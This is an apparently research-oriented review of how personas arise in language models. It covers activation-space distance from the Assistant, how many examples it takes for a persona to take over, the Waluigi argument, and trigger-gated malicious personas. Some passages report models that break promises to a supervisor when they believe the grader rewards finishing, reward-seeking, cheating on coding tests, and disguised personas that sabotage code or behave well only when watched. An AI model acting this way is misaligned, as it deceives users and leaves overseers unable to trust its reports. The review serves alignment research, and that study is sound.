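Other researchers have measured how far personas lie from the Assistant without trying to elicit a takeover. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role. The researchers kept the responses that expressed the role and averaged the model's internal activations over them to get the role's position.

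The positions differed most along one direction, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The Assistant's distance from the evaluators' end was at most 3% of the full range, but it was not close to either end of the next nine directions. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average activations and those of the roles.

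A model's position on this axis is somewhat related to how easily a persona takes over. When a system prompt assigned a role such as economist or debugger, the models often still called themselves AIs. When Lu and colleagues steered them away from the Assistant, they more often took on the role completely, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of experience. Strong steering tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose whatever the assigned role, so moving a model away from the Assistant does not ensure that it adopts the chosen persona.

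The map doesn't show how probable each role is. Lu and colleagues instructed the models to play the roles, so a role the models would almost never adopt on their own could get as precise a position as a common one. They also passed the post-trained Gemma's responses through its base version, and the main directions were nearly identical in the two models. This suggests the base model already distinguished characters in the same way, but not that it was equally likely to write as each of them.

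Distance along the axis also does not measure what a character is like. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model that had played the demon gave more harmful answers afterwards.

In long conversations, the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. A model that steadily accumulated evidence would carry over more from earlier turns. The result is closer to the short memory that Gupta and colleagues found in post-trained Llama, though ordinary conversation is less uniform than a series of examples.

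Which persona is "nearest to the Assistant" also depends on the measure. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many recurring patterns called features. A caring character named Jane was the most similar to the Assistant by shared features for tone and concepts. But the features that bring out the Assistant when researchers strengthen them were most active for a robot persona.

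### Activation distance, surprise and claims of authorship

G. compared several measures of distance for the same 22 characters, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The first, distance inside the model, was the distance between the model's average activations under a prompt naming the character and its average activations as the default Assistant. The second was the probability that the Assistant would claim to have written the character's summaries. The third was the entropy gap, or how much more uncertain the model was about each next token of the summaries when reading them as the Assistant than when reading them as the character.

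| Measures compared | Correlation across 22 characters |
|---|---|
| Activation distance and claims of authorship | −0.88 |
| Entropy gap and claims of authorship | −0.81 |
| Activation distance and entropy gap | +0.66 |

The Assistant therefore disowned the text of characters that were far from it by either of the other two measures. These three fairly different measurements agree, which is good evidence that the model has some consistent representation of how much a character differs from the Assistant.

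The agreement mostly disappears when the Assistant isn't involved. As a pirate, the model claimed to have written a dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed a pirate's text with a probability of only 0.30. An ordinary distance can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. When G. had other characters judge authorship, the average correlation between distance and claims was only −0.26, ranging from −0.74 for Shakespeare to +0.29 for a conspiracy theorist.

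For the most distinctive characters, a better predictor was how much less uncertain the character was about a text than the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters as the reference point in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well across the distinctive characters. If the Assistant is a special reference point in post-trained models, a takeover point measured from it may not apply to a conversation that starts with another character, or to a base model that has no default Assistant.

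Whole examples can also be too coarse a unit for measuring vivid characters. In G.'s surprisal experiment, the first 20 tokens of answers by a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant had two to three times as much surprisal under a plain assistant prompt as under the character's own prompt. By token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably. If the model can update most of the way to the character within a single answer, all three characters might have an N* of 1 or 2, and only a count of tokens or nats would distinguish them.

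### Whether distance and prompt length agree

No published study appears to correlate the number of examples needed to elicit a persona with that persona's distance from the Assistant in activation space. The closest work tracks a model's position in that space as examples accumulate.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random sources, such as biased dice. The network learned a separate vector for each source. Partway through a sequence, its state was approximately a weighted average of these vectors, plus terms for the position and the latest token, and the weights matched the Bayesian posterior over sources. For sequences from a source absent from training, the network used a set of directions nearly perpendicular to these vectors. Yan and colleagues also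 applied the method to an instruction-tuned language model in the persona experiments of Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, where the weights again followed the accumulating evidence much as a posterior would. Unlike in the small transformers, there was no known prior over personas to check the weights against.

This picture explains why a persona's distance from the Assistant need not match its prior. The distance between their vectors reflects how differently the two characters make the model write. The prior is the weight the persona has before the prompt includes any examples. A pirate could be far from the Assistant and have a prior of 1 in 100, while a slightly dishonest assistant could be close by and have a prior of 1 in a million.

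The missing correlation could be positive or negative. Distant characters could be rarer, so they would have a larger deficit and need more examples to overcome it. But G. found that their text also provides more evidence, which would reduce the number of examples needed, as in the earlier case where the pirate took over before the librarian.

The 275 roles would be a convenient starting point for an experiment. A researcher could write matched sets of examples for about thirty of them, record complete curves in a base model and a post-trained one, and estimate the initial deficit and the evidence rate separately. Correlating each estimate with activation distance would be more informative than correlating only N* with distance, because distance could be related to both quantities in ways that cancel out in N*.

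## Hard cases: personas that imitate the assistant and personas tied to a trigger

Prompt length can make a persona that behaves almost exactly like the Assistant look far rarer than it is, so estimating the evidence rate separately matters most for such personas. It can also make a persona with a trigger look more common than it is, because a few words bring the persona out even if it almost never appears without them.

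### A persona that rarely gives itself away

Consider a persona that does something revealing, such as sabotaging a user's code, in 1% of its answers, while the Assistant does so in 0.01%. One revealing answer favours the persona by log(0.01/0.0001), or 4.6 nats. Each ordinary answer counts against it by 0.01 nats, because the Assistant gives ordinary answers slightly more often. A typical example of the persona's behaviour therefore supplies only

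κ = 0.01 × 4.605 − 0.99 × 0.00995 ≈ 0.036 nats.

With prior log-odds of −10 (a prior of about 1 in 22,000), the disguised persona takes over after about 276 typical examples. An overt persona with the same prior, whose examples supply 2 nats each, takes over after 5. If the prompt contains only revealing answers, the disguised persona takes over after 3.

The choice of examples can therefore change N* by a factor of about 90 while the prior stays the same. Even if the disguised persona had a prior of 1 in 8, it would need 54 typical examples and still rank far behind the overt one.

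The number of examples needed also varies widely around the figure of 276. Nearly all the evidence comes from the revealing answers, and the persona usually takes over at the third one. In about a tenth of random prompts, the third revealing answer appears within the first 110 examples, and in another tenth it appears after the 530th.

Dividing by the evidence rate would correct the ranking, but κ now depends on how often the Assistant shows a behavior that is very rare for it. If the true rate were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, κ would be 0.014, and a takeover after 276 examples would imply a prior of about 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 22,000.

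The takeover would also be hard to notice. When the two characters are equally likely, only about 0.5% of answers would be revealing, so a researcher would need about 600 answers to expect three revealing ones. A better test would use questions on which the two characters usually differ, if researchers can find them.

A training-gaming character may reveal itself only when it expects no consequences. Examples in which it knows that developers are watching would then not distinguish it from the assistant, and adding more of them would not bring it out. A character may need a long prompt because it is disguised rather than rare, so a long prompt is only weak evidence against Carlsmith's argument that a schemer may be the nearest high-reward character.

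### The Waluigi argument

In a well-known argument, Nardo (2023) predicts that disguised characters will eventually reveal themselves without any special prompt. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* names the well-behaved character after Nintendo's Luigi and its opposite after his rival Waluigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the opposite property.

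Nardo gives three related reasons. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, so in a story about a tyranny that controls breakfast, a character who insists on hating croissants may secretly love them. Specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little. And stories with a hero usually have a villain with the opposite qualities.

A description of a good character also fits anyone pretending to be that character. Suppose a sincere character has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a secret rebel has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. After a long description that fits both equally well and no other character, the rebel's probability is about 1%, and its deficit has fallen from 13.8 nats to 4.6. Measuring the rebel's N* from this point would make the rebel look much more common than it was before the description.

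Nardo then argues that the model will tend to end up as the rebel:

1. The chatbot starts as a mixture of a sincere character and a pretender.
2. Some acts are likely for the pretender and very unlikely for the sincere character, such as declaring a love of croissants.
3. The mixture therefore has some chance of producing such an act in each reply.
4. Once it does, the sincere character's probability falls to almost nothing and stays there.
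5. No act is likely for the sincere character and very unlikely for the pretender, because the pretender imitates the sincere character.

Nardo concludes that the model can settle on the pretender but never on the sincere character, so a long enough conversation will end with the pretender. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become polite again. These were striking conversations that users chose to share, so they are weak evidence of how often this happened.

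Commenters on the post pointed out a gap between the fifth step and the conclusion. No single polite reply can rule out the pretender, but many polite replies can make it very improbable. In one commenter's example, the sincere character always writes A, the pretender writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the sincere character, so after five As the pretender's probability is 3%. Before any output, the chance that a B will ever appear is 50%, the same as the pretender's prior.

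When an exact Bayesian predictor samples from its own predictions, a persona's average probability does not change. Falck and colleagues tested this martingale property with coin flips. ItLimits the chance that a persona ever reaches even odds to at most twice its prior. For the disguised persona with a prior of 1 in 22,000, at most about 1 in 11,000 conversations sampled this way would reach takeover, however long they ran. A user's text can still bring the persona out, because the model did not sample that text.

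Nardo accepted that the commenters might be right about the mathematics, and others defended the conclusion by pointing out that real models have limited context windows. With a window of ten letters, the pretender's probability in the example cannot fall below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear, after about 2,000 letters on average. If the pretender writes only Bs from then on, the model never returns to the sincere character.

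This reply is much weaker for long windows, since with a window of 100 letters the average wait would be about 10³⁰ letters. But a model may discount old evidence long before that evidence leaves the window. If the model discounted evidence at the rate Gupta and colleagues measured in base Llama, and kept the even prior, the pretender's probability would never fall below about 0.3%. Forgetting also matters more for a subtler pretender, because one that slips once in 100 replies would still have a probability of 27% after 100 clean replies.

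Nardo also conceded that these transitions "aren't inevitable", since a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. The remaining claim is that the sincere character's probability rises slowly and can fall again, while the pretender's can jump to nearly 1 in a single token.

Another commenter questioned whether the model's prior includes a character who behaves well forever. If every character had a 0.1% chance of turning bad in each reply, 63% of characters would have turned bad within 1,000 replies, and this would be consistent with Bayes' rule. Whether models drift therefore depends largely on how often characters change in the text the models learned from, which the argument about pretenders cannot establish.

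Nardo also argues that training on human ratings cannot remove pretenders, because they give the approved answers too. This is true of a pretender that always gives approved answers during training. But as a commenter replied, such training does not favour the pretender over the sincere character either. If both would give the same rated answers, the odds between them stay the same. Nardo concludes that this kind of training is irreparably inadequate and probably makes catastrophe more likely, but that conclusion requires a reason why pretenders would become more likely relative to sincere characters.

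### A theorem about Luigi and Waluigi

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of the effect, but they combine personas differently. Instead of averaging the personas' probabilities, they multiply them, with each persona's weight βᵢ as an exponent:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

Under this multiplicative rule, one persona can make a reply unlikely by giving it a very low probability. If two equally weighted personas give a reply probabilities of 90% and 0.01%, averaging gives about 45%, while the multiplicative rule gives about 3%.

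Lee and colleagues prefer this rule because, unlike averaging, it can produce a combination that every persona scores as better than acting alone. They treat such combinations as stable and ask what happens when training gives Luigi more weight while keeping the model close to where it was.

Each persona has a profile v, which is its log-probability for every outcome minus the average under the whole model. Waluigi's profile points against Luigi's, so their inner product ⟨v_W, v_L⟩ is negative. If Luigi's weight rises by δ and the model's log-probabilities may change by at most ε overall, then in the simplest case Waluigi's weight must rise by at least

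(δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖) / |⟨v_W, v_L⟩|,

apart from a small error term. More weight on Luigi pushes the model's behaviour one way, so another change in the weights has to push it back.

The simplest case requires that Waluigi is the only persona opposed to Luigi and that no Luigi-like persona loses weight. The weights have a fixed total, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, some other persona must lose it. Under these conditions, only a persona exactly neutral towards Luigi can lose weight, so the conditions contradict each other if there are no neutral personas. The general theorem also allows other Luigi-like personas to lose weight, in which case Waluigi may not need to gain any.

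The theorem also depends on the limit on overall change, since Waluigi doesn't need to grow if ε is large enough. Developers often penalise large changes during post-training, but they still want the model's behaviour to change. The theorem does not predict N*, because its weights are exponents rather than probabilities.

In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that when only a small change is allowed, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Tice and colleagues made a similar suggestion about early exposure to bad behaviour.

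### Personas tied to a trigger

In reply to the drift objection, Nardo suggested that the remaining pretenders are deceptive from the start, and that each has its own phrase that would trigger it. A very short prompt can elicit such a persona even if the persona is very rare. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in a million, a persona follows it half the time, and the persona appears nowhere else. The persona's prior is 1 in 2 million, but the phrase alone raises its probability to one half. The inequality between surprisal and prior still holds, because a short phrase can be very improbable.

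Fine-tuning can create such personas with little data. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 examples with a trigger, in which the assistant was malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, and on the same 500 requests without the trigger, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Afterwards, the trigger, a rare word or short phrase, sharply increased the trained trait. Without it, the trait stayed near its original level, even though half of the fine-tuning examples had shown it.

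The cue need not be deliberate. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them questions unrelated to code. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. A short formatting instruction that made the questions resemble the code examples raised these rates a great deal.

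| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with the instruction | GPT-4.1, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% multiplies the ratio of insecure to harmless examples by 36, an increase of 3.6 nats in log-odds. The log-odds of a misaligned answer rose by only 0.15 nats in GPT-4o and 0.52 in GPT-4.1. This is probably because the harmless examples were ordinary conversation, so text resembling a coding task was paired with insecure code in every mix. How often the persona appears after the cue seems to matter more than how often it appears overall. On some questions, misalignment fell as the share of insecure code increased.

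Later training on harmless conversations had a larger effect. After 10,000 of these conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the instruction, about ten times the rate without it.

These experiments also weaken some of the evidence for the persona selection model. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control experiment in which the user asks for the insecure code, then framed the test questions as material for a class, a framing similar to that of the training requests. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the standard questions, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, asking for the code apparently confined the misaligned character to a narrower setting instead of preventing it.

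Another experiment shows that cues can be unstable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers in Hitler's persona, all with the same formatting request, among 3,000 harmless examples. When given the formatting request, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten more models with an added system prompt that made the answers look like role-play. In most of these models, the persona almost disappeared without the system prompt and appeared nearly 100% of the time with it.

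Some system prompts that shared only a few words with the original, or meant the opposite, also produced the persona. One harmless prompt had no effect in some models and produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others. The models differed only in their random seed, so the length of a prompt that works can depend on chance as well as on the training data.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied why some behaviours appear only with a cue while others spread. They trained 120 models, covering four behaviours and 15 system prompts in each of two model families. For each model, they compared how often the behaviour appeared under its training prompt and under other prompts. Behaviours spread less when the training prompt had moved the model's internal activations farther from their default position. The correlation averaged 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in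 Llama-3.1-8B. Changing this distance also changed how much a behaviour spread. When they first trained the model to respond to a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, and then trained it to cheat on coding tasks under that prompt, the cheating spread almost completely to other prompts.

They could also do the reverse by penalising changes in the model's default behaviour while it learned something new under a generic system prompt. One of the behaviours was a habit of mentioning goblins, modelled on a quirk in an OpenAI chatbot.

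| Model and behaviour | Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen, goblins | With penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, cheating at code | Ordinary | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen, cheating at code | With penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama, cheating at code | Ordinary | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama, cheating at code | With penalty | 86.7% | 24.5% |

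This is the clearest evidence that a behavior can become less frequent without needing a longer prompt to elicit it. After the penalty, the goblins' log-odds under other prompts had fallen by 2.6 nats, but the same short prompt brought them out slightly more often than before. These were single habits rather than whole characters, but the gated personas in Personascope behaved similarly.

Counting how often a persona appears in unprompted text would miss one that needs a cue, unless the sample were large enough to contain the cue. Measuring N* can overstate how accessible such a persona is if the examples happen to include the cue. Repeating the measurement in several formats would help detect this, since a persona that takes over after 3 examples in one format and 60 in another is probably responding to the format.

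### Behaviour that belongs to no persona

In the cases so far, every behaviour has come from a character, overt or disguised. Marks and colleagues discuss whether this is always true of AI assistants. One view is that the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. The opposite view, often illustrated by a tentacled monster (a "shoggoth") wearing a mask, is that the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them.

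An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, whose denial would be true, whenever the Olympics come up.

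In the version with Bob, the system misleads users although neither character is dishonest. A researcher could count how many examples it takes to bring out a dishonest persona, but that would not measure this deception.

A model might also continue a conversation as a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without ever intending to. Examples of corrupt behaviour would measure only the prior mass of a corrupt character, not the probability of that plot.

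There is limited evidence on how much behaviour lies outside personas. When text lacks the usual chat format, post-trained models mostly continue it as a base model would, which counts against a strong version of the monster view. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject when continuing certain dangerous documents, even though no assistant appears in them. Marks and colleagues think this could reflect the model's own aims, or the Assistant's traits carrying over into other text.

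They also point out that networks can learn superhuman chess through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona. More post-training gives a language model more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour without one, although they had not noticed their theory's predictions becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Changing what the model believes instead of showing it examples

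Examples are least useful when an aligned model and a misaligned one would give the same answers. This is usually the case with reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

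They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party wants, and never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of programs written in a given style, the measure is

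gap = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

where the logit is the log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues did not state these preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such an odd claim or recognise it as a test. They checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It generally identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

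They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) grew during the run. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little.

The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by breaking the promise.

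| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 0.7 nats |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 4.2 nats |

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. On short Python tasks, the average difference in how often the model used the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Another organisation trained both cheating models, so they are a fairer check than the three models trained for the purpose.

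Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model could mean only that the beliefs did not take hold. Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief, and more capable models might notice that someone had implanted it. The rising trend comes from a single training run.

A gap in nats measures how far a belief changes behaviour. Although it resembles the log-odds estimate one might get from N*, it does not give the prior mass of a reward-seeking character. The growth during reinforcement learning also suggests that much of the tendency arose after pretraining. The test works whether the tendency belongs to a persona or to some other mechanism. However, it gives the same result for a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being modified, so it cannot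 distinguish schemers from other reward-seekers.
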